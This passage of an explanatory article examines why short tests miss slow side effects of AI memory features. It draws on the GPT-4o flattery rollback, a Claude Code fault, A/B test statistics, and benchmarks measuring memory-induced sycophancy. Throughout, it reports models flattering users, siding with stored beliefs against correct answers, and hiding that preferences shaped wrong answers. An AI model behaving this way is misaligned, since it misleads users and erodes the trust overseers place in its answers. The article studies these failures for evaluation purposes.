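Users' complaints were also hard to interpret. On March 4, Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning to make Claude Code faster, and people were already complaining that it seemed less intelligent. At first, Anthropic had trouble distinguishing these complaints from the normal variation in feedback. Because the changes affected different users at different times, their combined effect looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause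 of the reasoning fault.

The third change was an instruction in the system prompt to keep answers short. Anthropic tested it internally for several weeks, found no decline in the evaluations it ran, and released it on April 16. A wider set of evaluations later showed that the instruction lowered scores on one of them by 3%, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20. The original tests hadn't detected the drop because they didn't include that evaluation.

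### Anthropic's remedies

Anthropic promised to have more of its staff use the exact public version of Claude Code. It also promised to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to the system prompt, and to keep removing lines one at a time to see what each does. For any change that might make Claude less intelligent, it said it would add more evaluations, gradual rollouts and "soak periods", during which the change runs under observation before the developer goes further.

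Anthropic didn't say how long a soak period would last or how many users each stage would include. The rule also depends on someone recognizing the risk in advance. Engineers thought of the March 26 change as a way to save computing power, so they might not have applied the rule to it.

Anthropic is also improving its automated code review. It later ran the tool on the faulty code. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging, but Anthropic already knew which code was faulty. It also doesn't report how often Opus 4.7 raises false alarms, and engineers soon learn to ignore a reviewer that raises them constantly.

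### Missing measurements and missing conditions

| | GPT-4o update | Claude Code fault |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer checked | Ability, safety, user ratings and return visits | Code, automated tests and staff use |
| What was missing | A measurement of sycophancy | Sessions that continued after an idle hour |
| Who noticed | Some expert testers before launch, then users | Users |
| Time from release to reversal | Four days until the rollback began, about five until it ended | 15 days |

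OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o gave the flattering model to real users, but OpenAI didn't measure how much it flattered them. In the Claude Code case, a tester who saw Claude forget its own reasoning would have recognized a fault, but the tests didn't create the conditions that made it forget.

Tests could miss a slow side effect of memory in both ways at once. A soak period with real users would include people with many stored memories, but it wouldn't help if the developer measured only whether people liked the answers. The GPT-4o users in the A/B test may well have had stored memories already, but their ratings favored the new model.

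### The argument for finding problems in live use

Both episodes could be used to defend releasing changes to users and watching closely. Users noticed the flattery within hours of the update, which OpenAI reversed within days. OpenAI argues that its evaluations can't catch everything and that real-world use helps it spot subtle problems. Automated monitoring can reveal problems too. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a new version of o4-mini, another of its models, after less than a week because monitoring had detected more potentially harmful content.

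This is a good argument for monitoring, and for a slower release than the GPT-4o update got. OpenAI expanded the update from the first users outside the A/B test to all users in about a day, when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If it had stopped at 1% for the weekend, it would probably have heard the same complaints while exposing far fewer people.

Going back to the old model also would not by itself have deleted any memories ChatGPT saved during those days. OpenAI's two posts don't mention any check of those memories. The Georgetown brief raises the related question of how OpenAI told users that the answers they had received might have validated their doubts or encouraged impulsive decisions.

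The main objection is that slow effects don't produce a sudden wave of complaints. The version that OpenAI restored is an example. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it was a late March release known internally as GG, and one of the versions that Altman described as too sycophantic. OpenAI chose it over an older version, which would have lost gains in math, science and coding. GG had already been the default for about four weeks, and with an adjusted system prompt it remained the default for roughly another 100 days, until GPT-5 arrived in August.

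Warning signs had appeared in March, when Altman and other leaders received emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into the emails. But the company's investigators were searching conversations for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, not for psychological distress. The Times later found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, although its report doesn't establish how many involved GG or whether memory played a part.

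By the end of April OpenAI knew that GG was too flattering and chose to keep it, so GG isn't purely a case of missed detection. Still, the milder GG didn't prompt a rollback in four weeks, while the stronger HH prompted one in four days. One likely reason is that users could compare HH with the ChatGPT they had used earlier that week.

Even a sudden change can go uncorrected for weeks if its effects are modest. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI accidentally reduced how long GPT-5.2 reasoned in its "Extended" setting and didn't restore the old level until February 4.

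A gradual effect of memory would be even harder to notice. If an assistant becomes slightly more agreeable as it learns about someone, that person never sees a sudden change from one day to the next. Users' memory stores also grow at different speeds, so one user might notice a change in March and another in July. Their complaints would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation, as the Claude Code reports were, and engineers couldn't trace them to a release date.

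## Why one session or a short trial misses slow effects

A test can miss a slow side effect because the effect is rare, because each user faces the risk many times, because the effect grows as the memory store fills, or because the assistant and the user gradually change each other. Testers can find rare failures by running more conversations, and they can calculate the effect of repeated exposure. To catch effects that grow with the store or arise from mutual influence, they need a test that includes a history.

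### Rare failures

If testers run 3,000 conversations and see no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 0.1%. At that rate, the chance of 3,000 conversations in a row without a failure is 0.999^3,000, or about 5%, so testers can rule out only higher rates with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials. An assistant that held a million conversations a day could have nearly 1,000 failures daily and still pass this test about one time in 20. To lower the limit to 0.01%, testers would need 30,000 conversations without a failure.

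A small rise in an existing problem is harder to detect. Imagine that a memory feature raised the weekly share of ChatGPT users with possible signs of emotional reliance from OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% to 0.18%. Among 900 million weekly users, that would be 270,000 more people. The number of users an A/B test needs in each group is approximately

n ≈ 16p(1 − p)/δ²

where p is the share of users affected and δ is the difference to detect. The 16 comes from rounding up 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². It gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. With p at 0.15% and δ at 0.03 percentage points, each group needs about 270,000 users. With p halfway between the two rates, it needs about 290,000.

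This assumes that software can identify every affected user without flagging anyone else. If it also wrongly flagged one in 1,000 unaffected users, each group would need about 470,000 people.

A company with hundreds of millions of users can run an A/B test of that size, but clinicians can't read that many transcripts. Rarity is mainly a problem for small tests, because a large enough A/B test can detect a rare effect in two weeks if the effect appears in that time.

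### Many sessions per user

If a failure occurs in 0.1% of sessions and sessions are independent, someone who opens 200 chats has about an 18% chance of at least one failure (1 − 0.999^200).

This calculation uses only the failure rate per session, which a single-session test can measure, so it isn't an argument for multi-session tests.

The 18% figure is probably too high, because failures tend to cluster among certain users. Suppose one user in ten has a 1% risk of failure in each session and the rest have none. The average risk is still 0.1%, but after 200 sessions only about 8.7% of all users will have had a failure, and the at-risk users will have had an average of two each. Testers can also find such differences by running single sessions with many kinds of simulated user. The arithmetic is invalid only when one session changes the risk in the next, which can happen when a memory store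 connects them.

### A store that fills up

Many people in a trial start with little or nothing in memory. A mistaken entry can't affect an answer until the assistant saves it, and an assistant with three entries has fewer chances to bring up an irrelevant one than an assistant with 300. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026), a perspective piece, argues that risk can build up across sessions and memory updates in ways that tests at a single moment miss. Its curve of rising risk is an illustration and doesn't show measured data.

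Suppose an assistant without memory gives a clearly flattering answer to 5% of users in a given week, and memory adds 0.1 percentage points for each week of use. The rate is 5.2% in week 2 and 10.2% in week 52, even though the feature hasn't changed. A tester who measured only in week 2 would report an effect of 0.2 points and miss its growth to 5.2 points by week 52.

The week 2 effect is also much harder to detect. By the same formula, a test would need more than 190,000 users in each group to find it, compared with about 420 for the week 52 effect. A trial with 10,000 users in each group would very likely find no statistically significant effect of memory on flattery in week 2, and the developer could honestly report that result.

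Even a precise measurement in week 2 wouldn't show how an effect changes later, and some effects level off. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities at a one-day meeting on how short experiments relate to long-term results. According to the paper, when a social media platform changes how it ranks posts, the effect on daily users can take about a month to reach half its final size. If memory followed the same pattern, a two-week trial would measure a little over a quarter of the eventual effect. An effect of 0.2 points in week 2 would then level off at about 0.7 points instead of climbing to 5.2.

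### Answers that change the user

A memory store can fill up without the assistant influencing what the user says, as when she mentions her job, her sister and her running shoes and the software records them. Feedback begins when the assistant's answers change what she says next. The laptop buyer's remark about being careful with money is an example, because it seemed to confirm the false entry about her job.

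Feedback can also lead the assistant to remove an entry, as might have happened if she had answered, "Why would I be short of money?"

In a simple model, memory adds 0.1 percentage points to the flattery rate each week, as before, while users correct or reinforce the effect already present. Next week's effect, in percentage points, is r times this week's effect, plus 0.1. Without feedback, r is 1. If users' corrections remove a tenth of the effect each week, r is 0.9. If their replies add a twentieth, r is 1.05.

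| Illustrative effect of memory, in percentage points | Week 2 | Week 12 | Week 52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users correct the assistant (r = 0.9) | 0.19 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| No feedback (r = 1) | 0.20 | 1.2 | 5.2 |
| Users reinforce it (r = 1.05) | 0.205 | 1.6 | 23 |

In week 2 the three cases look the same. With the same 5% starting rate, a test would then need about 35 million users in each group to tell the first row from the last, but only about 12,000 by week 12. For this kind of effect, running the test ten weeks longer helps far more than adding millions of users.

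The 23 is not a forecast. The values of r are invented, and real reinforcement would slow down at some point, if only because the rate can't pass 100%. Finding out how strongly memory and users influence each other would take experiments and studies of people.

### What ratings and clicks leave out

A longer trial helps only if it measures the right thing. Approval ratings did not reveal the flattery in OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o, and memory may make them even less reliable. An assistant that knows a user's opinions can agree with them more precisely, and the user may rate its answers more highly as a result.

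Measures of activity can mislead too. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment on Microsoft's news homepage in which a button for the Mail app replaced the one for Outlook.com. Clicks on the button rose by 28% and clicks on the whole page by 4.7%, which looked like a success, but the extra clicks shrank rapidly from day to day. The researchers concluded that people had expected Outlook.com, clicked again when the Mail app opened instead, and gradually learned to stop. Microsoft ended the experiment early to avoid annoying them. In another case, a bug showed users a blank page, and page views jumped because people kept refreshing it.

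A faulty memory feature could produce the same kind of false success, because a user who has to explain three times that she is not changing jobs sends more messages than one whose assistant remembered correctly.

The Mail button is also an example of a novelty effect, in which people respond to a change because it is unfamiliar. The opposite is a primacy effect, in which use grows as people get used to the change. Memory could plausibly have both effects. Users may be delighted the first time an assistant remembers their dog's name and stop noticing by the tenth, while their trust in its advice slowly increases.

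People who leave during a trial can also skew later comparisons. *Statistical Challenges in Online Controlled Experiments* (2022), a review of A/B testing methods, describes a study at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in which some users saw many more ads than others. Many of the users who saw more ads stopped using Bing, so a later comparison mostly covered the people who could tolerate them.

Suppose, for example, that memory makes answers clearly worse for 500 of the 10,000 users in a trial, and 300 of those 500 leave within three months while everyone else stays. A survey of the remaining 9,700 would find 200 people with the problem, or about 2%, although memory had made answers worse for 5% of the original group. The average rating might even rise as the least satisfied users left.

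When measuring clicks or time spent, analysts can keep users who didn't return in the data by counting them as zero, as Sadeghi and colleagues describe. This doesn't work for wellbeing, because a person who stopped using an assistant may be relieved, indifferent or in serious trouble. To measure it, the developer would have to contact a sample of those who left.

Dependence distorts the data in the opposite direction, because people who come to rely on an assistant are especially likely to stay and be counted as loyal customers.

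Comparing users who have full memory stores with users who have nearly empty ones is also risky. Sadeghi and colleagues point out that people who participate on the most days of an experiment are probably the most engaged, so a trend across days of use can reflect who these people are. Someone with 300 memory entries may have talked to the assistant every evening because she was already lonely. Comparisons between opt-in users and everyone else have the same problem. Random assignment solves it, as long as the groups stay intact.

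### Control groups that last for months

The most direct way to detect a slow effect is to keep memory off for a randomly chosen group for as long as the effect might take to appear. Most A/B tests are much shorter. According to Sigerson and colleagues, typical experiments last between three days and three months, and in one survey of 13 organizations, most ran for two weeks or less. But they also found at least seven platforms that have tested single features for three months or longer.

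Google's search advertising team developed an influential method for such tests. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) studied whether people who see poor ads learn to ignore ads in general, an effect they call ads blindness. Showing one group more ads for several months and comparing its clicks with a control group's doesn't isolate this effect, because the groups see different pages throughout. The difference in clicks combines the immediate effect of the extra ads with the slow change in users' habits, and seasonal shifts or other updates to the system can easily hide the slow change.

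The team added a period at the end of the experiment when both groups saw identical ads. Any difference that remained had to come from what they had experienced before. To avoid waiting months for a result, the researchers also gave the new version to a fresh random sample each day, for that day only, and compared these people with the group that had been seeing it all along. Both groups saw the same version that day, so a difference in their behavior reflected their different histories.

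Users' willingness to click on ads changed gradually, slowing as it approached a new level. The treatments usually lasted about three months. Partly because of this work, Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years, with good results for users and for the business. Hohnhold and colleagues note that short tests might have supported showing more ads to make more money.

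A developer could adapt the method to memory. It would give memory to one group for three months, keep it off for another, and then switch it off for both for two weeks. If the first group still asked for more reassurance than the second, the people themselves had probably changed, since neither group's assistant could use a memory store any longer. A difference that vanished as soon as memory went off would point to the store instead. (The switch could upset people who had grown used to memory, so the developer would have to separate this reaction from a lasting change.)

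Comparing a long-term group with a new daily sample is harder to interpret for memory than for ads. After three months, the people in the long-term group have had time to change, and their memory stores have had time to fill, so the comparison would measure both changes together.

*Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) lists two of the main drawbacks of long experiments: they tie up a share of the users for a long time, and they can delay improvements to the product. Sigerson and colleagues add that the team has to maintain the old version and withhold a better one from some people.

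For memory, some of these drawbacks should be smaller than usual. The version without memory already exists, because users can switch the feature off. The control group can also be a tiny share of users. One in 1,000 ChatGPT users is about 900,000 people, roughly three times the number needed to detect the rise from 0.15% to 0.18%. The developer wouldn't have to delay the launch for everyone else, either.

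The other drawbacks mainly involve the control group. Some would be subscribers who had paid for a feature they didn't receive, and some would turn memory on if the developer let them. If half the control group did, the difference between the groups would shrink by about half, and the test would need around four times as many people. The developer also has to decide in advance what would end the experiment early. If analysts check the results every week for a year and stop at the first significant difference, they have 52 chances to mistake random variation for a real effect. Sequential tests, which set a stricter standard to allow for repeated checks, avoid most of these false alarms.

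It is also hard to keep track of people in long experiments. In studies that identify users by browser cookies, more than 75% can be lost because their cookies disappear, according to the 2022 review. If they return, they may be counted as new users and placed in the other group. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* (Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues, 2016) warns that such problems can affect the result more than the change being tested. Assistants that require an account mostly avoid the cookie problem. But a family may share an account, and a person in the control group may use another company's assistant with memory on.

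A more serious difficulty is that developers replace the model every few months, and each new model uses notes saved by earlier ones. Suppose a flattering model saved "User's business plan is exceptionally strong." A less flattering successor may treat the note as a fact and encourage the user to borrow money.

Random assignment still gives a fair comparison in this case, since both groups receive the new model at the same time. But the result reflects a whole sequence of models and memory systems, and the developer can't easily tell which one was responsible. Sigerson and colleagues list these evolving treatments among the unsolved problems of long experiments. At each upgrade, a developer could get part of the answer by asking the new model the same questions twice, once with the memory store the old model wrote and once with a store the new model has rebuilt from the same chats. This would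 isolate the effect of the inherited notes, although the old model would still have influenced what the user said in those chats.

### Predicting later effects from early ones

Because long experiments are so expensive, many companies try to predict long-term effects from early measurements, called surrogates, taken in short experiments. A streaming service might find that people who watch on more days in their first two weeks are more likely to be subscribers a year later. It can then test a new feature for two weeks, measure how many viewing days the feature adds, and estimate the resulting change in subscriptions. A surrogate index is a formula that combines several such measurements.

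*Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) sets out two assumptions behind the method. Surrogacy means that once analysts have the early measurements, knowing who received the feature doesn't further help them predict the later outcome. The feature's entire long-term effect must therefore pass through what they measured early on. Comparability means that early and late results are related in the same way in the new experiment as in the old data.

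Both assumptions are doubtful for memory. The store keeps growing after the trial ends, so the feature can have later effects that don't show up in the first two weeks. Sigerson and colleagues point out more generally that a permanent change keeps affecting users after the experiment, which violates the classical form of surrogacy. Comparability is doubtful because memory may change why people return. In older data, people may have come back because ChatGPT was useful, but with memory on, more of them may come back because they feel it knows them. An expert in the workshop gave a similar warning about companies that find a link between activity on day 7 and activity on day 60, then send a notification every seven days to increase day 7 activity.

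A developer also can't build a surrogate for an outcome it has never measured. To predict dependence after a year from behavior in the first two weeks, it must have measured dependence after a year in at least some people.

Short experiments have a better record than these objections might suggest, however. The experts largely agreed that effects rarely change direction between the short and the long run. Microsoft researchers looked for an experiment in which a significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction, and found none. In 200 A/B tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023), an earlier paper on this work, argues that a company gains more from running many short tests than it loses by measuring long-term effects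 less reliably.

That is probably right for most changes to a website. A button that confuses people in the first week will seldom be popular a year later. But a memory store lasts much longer than two months, and an effect can change greatly in size even if its direction stays the same. In a long advertising experiment at Pandora, a music service, effects after a year could be more than double those at two months. At Pinterest, a notification badge raised daily use by 7% at first and by 2.5% later.

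The exceptions are also worryingly similar to sycophancy. Reversals are more common when a company changes how much weight it gives to content quality. Facebook switched off some quality signals, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month the group was more active on most measures, with about 0.4% more posts and other items displayed. After two years it was less active than users who still had the signals. YouTube did the reverse, ranking "trashy" videos lower. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it was higher than in the control group.

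Like clickbait, a flattering answer gets a good response now and may disappoint later. But some users may never tire of flattery. Their activity would then stay high for years, and no reversal in the company's figures would reveal the harm. The evidence that reversals are rare comes almost entirely from measures such as visits, viewing time and revenue. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce even for those measures, and it provides very little information about side effects that nobody recorded.

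### Prefilled stores as a substitute for months of use

If the problem is an empty memory store, a tester could fill it with a year's worth of realistic entries before a single session. Such a session takes minutes, exposes no real user to harm, and can run before launch. This is a strong objection to the claim that only long trials can detect slow effects.

Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, fed streams of routine office tasks to assistants with various memory systems. After every 200 interactions, they took a snapshot of each assistant's memory and asked the same 40 questions. The assistants couldn't save anything from these questions, so one question couldn't affect the answer to the next. The researchers also put each question to the same model without memory. They attributed an unsafe answer to memory only if the answer without memory was safe and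 they could trace the unsafe content to something the assistant had retrieved.

Keeping the questions fixed mattered because an assistant's tasks can also change over time. In an earlier comparison, the researchers had an assistant with memory work through 1,867 emails from one mailbox at Enron, dating from before the energy company's collapse. Its total failures rose over time, but so did those of an assistant without memory, at least partly because the emails became more numerous and more sensitive. Without the second assistant, the effect of the changing emails could have been mistaken for an effect of memory. With fixed questions, Al-Tawaha and colleagues still found that failures due to memory generally became more common as the memory store grew.

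Testers can account for accumulation by starting with a prefilled memory store, provided its contents are realistic. They should fill it by running a long series of conversations through the real memory system, as this experiment did with office tasks, rather than writing the entries by hand.

Prefilled stores also help with rare failures, because testers can easily run thousands of sessions and pick stores likely to cause trouble. But the rule of three still applies, so even if all 40 questions had produced safe answers, the true failure rate could have been around 7%. Al-Tawaha and colleagues used questions that had already caused failures in a pilot run, which makes effects easier to find but means the rates don't apply to ordinary use. Repetition doesn't need a separate test, because testers can calculate its effect once they know the failure rate at each stage of the store's growth.

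Replaying a history still doesn't test feedback between the assistant and the user, because the user's next message is fixed before the assistant answers the last one. If the assistant tells the laptop buyer to be careful with money, her later messages can't become more anxious in response, and if it flatters her, she can't ask for more. Even a large memory store built this way describes a person the assistant under test has not influenced.

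Testers could also use copies of real memory stores from people who have had memory for a year and agree to share them. These stores would contain the results of real feedback, including agreement that the assistant encouraged. They would be excellent material for testing the next model, but testers can't use them to clear the feature for its first launch because they wouldn't exist yet. They also don't show what the same people would have said and believed without memory, so the developer still needs a control group.

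The other option is to have a second model play the user and respond to each answer over many simulated weeks. This includes the feedback between user and assistant, and testers can run it before launch. But they have to assume how the user reacts. In the earlier table, a user who corrects a tenth of the effect each week ends the year with an effect of 1 point, and one who reinforces it by a twentieth ends with 23. Testers would have to observe real people for weeks to know which of the two is more realistic.

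## Experiments on models with stored memory

The quickest memory tests use memories that researchers wrote in advance. The tester asks the model the same question with and without those memories in the input, then compares the answers to isolate the memories' effect.

### Stores written in advance

In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models this way on 500 cases, each with one question and a store of 4 to 16 entries. In 200 cases, some entries concern a different part of the user's life from the question, and the model fails if one of them intrudes on the answer. In another 200, the store contains a belief or trait of the user, but the question calls for an objective answer. The model fails if it sides with the user, which the paper calls memory-induced sycophancy. In the other 100, a good answer requires the memories, so a model can't do well overall by ignoring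 its store.

For example, a user's stored memory might include that she struggled at school. If she asks how to read the dosage on a packet of painkillers, a model fails if it brings up her school years. This example is invented, but models failed at the highest rate when the stored entries were about education and the question was about health. In an example of sycophancy, the stored memory might include a manager's view that people who work from home are lazy. When he asks what research has found about remote work, the model gives him only studies that support his view.

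The researchers asked each model every question three times and counted a case as failed if any answer was bad. By that measure, the median model failed 53% of the intrusion cases and nearly 98% of the sycophancy cases (97% in the paper's abstract).

| Failure rate | Intrusion, one answer | Intrusion, any of three | Sycophancy, one answer | Sycophancy, any of three | Useful memory not fully used |
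|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.5% | 4% | 36% | 59% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 18% | 76% | 87.5% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 7% | 13% | 69.5% | 88% | 53% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 33.5% | 59.5% | 95.5% | 100% | 4% |
| Median of 18 models | 28% | 53% | 87% | 98% | 16.5% |

Counting the worst of three answers makes sense for a serious harm, but a user normally sees only one answer. When only one answer is counted, the median for intrusion is 28%, about half the worst-of-three figure, while the sycophancy figure hardly changes.

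The choice of cases matters much more. The researchers used an automated search to find difficult ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a small memory store and a question, three other models answered, and a judge model scored how badly they failed. The search then repeatedly varied the cases that had caused the worst failures. The researchers tested the best candidates on a second set of models, kept those that still caused failures, and had people discard any that looked unnatural. For intrusion, this reduced 875 candidates to 200. Selection on the second set of models alone raised failure rates on the intrusion cases by about 15 percentage points.

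So the rates are very weak evidence of how often the models fail in ordinary use. Suppose 10,000 ordinary questions include 100 that a stored belief could spoil, and a model fails 97 of those. A tester who searched for the 100 would report a failure rate of 97%, while one who sampled from all 10,000 would report about 1%. Pulipaka and colleagues say that their sycophancy cases "approximate deployment risk", but a search that favors cases where models fail can't support that claim, however realistic each case looks. The developers have also since replaced most of these models.

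The comparisons within the test are more useful. When the researchers gave models memories from a different case, sycophancy failure rates fell from 59–100% to 6–42%, so the content of the memories caused most of the failures. With no memories, five models still failed about 30% of the sycophancy cases on average. Some of these may not be real failures, because the judge could see the user's beliefs when the model couldn't, and may have counted answers that agreed with those beliefs by coincidence. The judge also made ordinary mistakes, and matched a human annotator's pass-or-fail verdict about 78% of the time.

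The researchers tested a simple fix that let a model see only entries close enough in meaning to the question. As they raised the threshold, intrusion fell from 50% to zero and sycophancy from 88% to 14%. But in the 100 cases that need memories, failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%, because the filter hid almost everything. Better instructions had milder side effects, but they mainly helped GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Three other models stayed highly sycophantic, so rules like those in Claude's system prompt may not work for another company's model.

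*PairPref* (2026) tests the same judgment with 1,227 pairs of situations, where a stored preference should guide the answer in one situation but not the other. Models often picked the appropriate reply from a set of options, yet applied the preference in both situations when they wrote their own replies. A model could therefore pass a multiple-choice question about the marathon runner's socks and still recommend running socks in a real chat.

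### A user's mistaken business analysis

Stored preferences can also lead a model to give a plainly wrong number. In *The Price of Agreement*, Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues (2026) asked eight models questions with known answers about companies' finances. For each question, they invented beliefs, preferences and past behavior for the user that pointed to a wrong answer. The researchers work at Writer, which sells AI systems to businesses.

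| Correct answers on one set of financial questions | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information about the user | 87% | 89% | 83% |
| Neutral information | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| User rejects the answer and proposes a wrong one | 87% | 69% | 71% |
| Misleading preferences in the prompt | 49% | 55% | 24% |
| Misleading preferences from a memory lookup | 79% | 73% | 39% |

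Neutral information did little harm, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the drop. For these three models, misleading preferences in the prompt did more harm than a user who openly insisted on a wrong answer. GPT-5.2 would have passed a test that checked only whether a model gives in to an argument. When preferences were in the prompt, more than half of each model's wrong answers did not mention that the preferences had played a part.

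Following a preference isn't always a mistake. If an analyst always leaves one-off costs out of profit, an assistant that does the same may be giving her what she wants, provided it tells her. The study didn't measure how often such preferences end up in memory, because the researchers wrote every one of them to contradict the right answer, rather than having memory software select and accumulate them. Using a second model to filter out biased preferences brought GPT-5.2 back up to 67% and Opus to 71%, still well below their original scores.

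### Notes compared with full conversations

Two studies tested whether a memory store influences a model more or less than the conversations behind it.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used real conversations. Researchers at MIT and Penn State asked US college students who already used AI regularly to take their everyday questions to a study chatbot for two weeks. The analysis covers the 38 who completed everything and passed attention checks. On average, they sent 90 messages over 10 different days, producing about 34,000 tokens of conversation. The chatbot ran on GPT-4.1 Mini and kept everything in one continuous chat.

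The researchers then asked five models for advice on disputes from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Each model answered with no history, with an artificial conversation, with a participant's full history, and with a memory profile summarizing that history. A judge model checked whether each answer pointed to any wrongdoing by the person asking.

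The memory profile increased overly agreeable answers by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini, and in all three it had a larger effect than the full conversation history. Llama 4 Scout became 25% more agreeable with the full history but didn't change significantly with the profile. GPT-5.1 didn't change significantly with either.

Some of the increase in agreeableness was unrelated to the user. Artificial conversations made Llama 15% more agreeable and Gemini 9%, which suggests that any friendly exchange in the input can make a model more agreeable. Testers who compare a full memory store only with an empty one would wrongly attribute this effect to the user's memories.

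The researchers also had two of the models explain political topics, and asked participants how closely each explanation reflected their views. The explanations leaned toward a participant's views only when the model could infer them. Claude Sonnet 4 did so at least roughly for 45% of participants, and GPT-4.1 Mini for 71%. In those cases, the explanations moved closer to the participant's views by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. This kind of sycophancy could increase as a memory store grows, if the added information makes a user's politics easier to infer.

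But the study only compared answers with and without two weeks of history, so it didn't measure any growth between two days and two weeks. The chatbot also had no memory feature while the participants used it, so none of them had reacted to a remembered mistake.

In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), also at Writer, studied what is lost when software turns a conversation into notes. Using about 600 questions from science, medicine and everyday morality, they had one model play a user with a mistaken belief and another play the assistant, for up to four turns each. They then ran each conversation through one of three commercial memory products (Mem0, MemOS or Zep) and gave a model the original question along with whatever the product had saved. The table gives the share of questions that GPT-5.2 had answered correctly without any history but now answered with the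 user's mistake.

| What GPT-5.2 received | Science and medicine | Morality |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone, asked again | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| The full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

(The top row isn't zero because a model can answer the same question differently the next time.)

On the moral questions, Mem0 kept an average of 1.3 notes per conversation, totaling about 47 tokens. Its notes misled the model about as often when the assistant had objected to the user's view and the user held firm (42.1%) as when the assistant had supported the user (43.7%). Zep's notes kept some of the objection, and its rate was 15.7% after an objection, compared with 24.8% after support. When the user admitted the mistake, Mem0's rate dropped to 6.9%. In the laptop story, the stored notes might have stayed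 the same if the assistant had only questioned the woman's plan to quit, but they could have been corrected if she had replied, "you're right, I was just angry."

Zep objected that Writer's prompt had told the model to answer "solely" from the retrieved memories, and that the notes had replaced the live conversation, which no vendor recommends. Both companies have a commercial interest in the dispute. But the researchers had tested part of this by varying the prompt and the notes separately. The memory prompts raised sycophancy to 1.84 times the level with chat history on the science questions and 1.31 times on the moral ones. The notes raised it to 2.38 and 1.55 times. Zep is therefore right that the wording matters, and the 41.2% figure probably overstates what users of a finished product would see, but the notes seem to matter more than the wording.

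In the experiment, correct user beliefs stored in memory influenced the models just as strongly as incorrect ones. When the stored belief was correct, models that had been wrong about a moral question switched to the right answer 72–87% of the time. They seem to defer to the notes whether or not the notes are true.

Mao and colleagues' experiment with planted claims also suggests that an agent's notes influence it. Lin and colleagues report that when the researchers in that study edited an agent's notes, the agent relied less on the claim. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) compares memory systems against both an empty history and the full history, which separates the effect of the notes from the effect of what the user originally said.

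### Stores that grow

None of these experiments followed a store as it filled up. Al-Tawaha and colleagues did, with the fixed questions, regular snapshots and matched runs without memory that make a growing effect visible. They built their stores from three sources:

- A medical practice, with about 4,000 artificial messages about prescriptions, test results and appointments. Thirteen storylines overlap, so many entries resemble one another.
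- A university registrar's office, with about 4,000 artificial messages over six semesters. Some students have deliberately similar names, such as Michael Johnson and Michelle Johnston.
- Real mailboxes from Enron, which are messier and add realism.

The researchers tested whether ordinary work alone could make an assistant less safe, so none of the artificial messages was an attack. They ran each stream of messages through eight memory designs.

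| Design | What it keeps and retrieves |
|---|---|
| Full memory | Everything, word for word |
| Short-term memory | Only the most recent items |
| Long-term memory | Everything, searched by similarity of meaning |
| Generative Agents | Original items plus reflections on them, ranked by recency, importance and similarity |
| MemoryBank | Summaries that replace the events of each period |
| Self-Controlled Memory | Each item with its own summary |
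| MemGPT | Several levels of storage, with older material summarized repeatedly |
| MemTree | A tree whose branches summarize the items below them |

Failures due to memory generally became more common as the stores filled, but the rates varied widely between memory designs. In the two artificial offices, they reached roughly 30–50% for long-term memory, Generative Agents, Self-Controlled Memory and MemTree, while short-term memory stayed fairly flat, often between 10% and 20%. Rates on the Enron mailboxes were lower, at about 5–15%, but they also rose as the stores filled, and the designs ranked similarly.

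The designs with steep increases tended to search widely through old material, and some often gave the model summaries instead of the original text. In one failure, two emails listed severance pay of £15,000 for one employee and £25,000 for another. The memory software summarized these as a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the assistant promised her £20,000, a figure that appeared in none of the emails. Background synthesis in a consumer assistant could make a similar mistake with a user's plans, although the study didn't test the memory systems built into ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

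The researchers also checked whether the order of events explained the increase. They shuffled the messages in blocks of 50 and then one by one, keeping the number of messages and the questions the same. The increase mostly remained after both shuffles, so the amount of stored material seems to matter more than its order. MemTree was an exception, with far fewer failures after the full shuffle. Lin and colleagues describe another experiment, MemForm, where changing the order in which software merges experiences could change an agent's later behavior, even though every experience was valid. Testers should therefore build some stores from the same chats in a different order.

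Most of these rates come from the questions picked in the pilot run, but a random set of harmless questions showed the same upward trend at lower rates. The random set is better evidence about ordinary work than PersistBench, because nobody chose the random questions for their difficulty.

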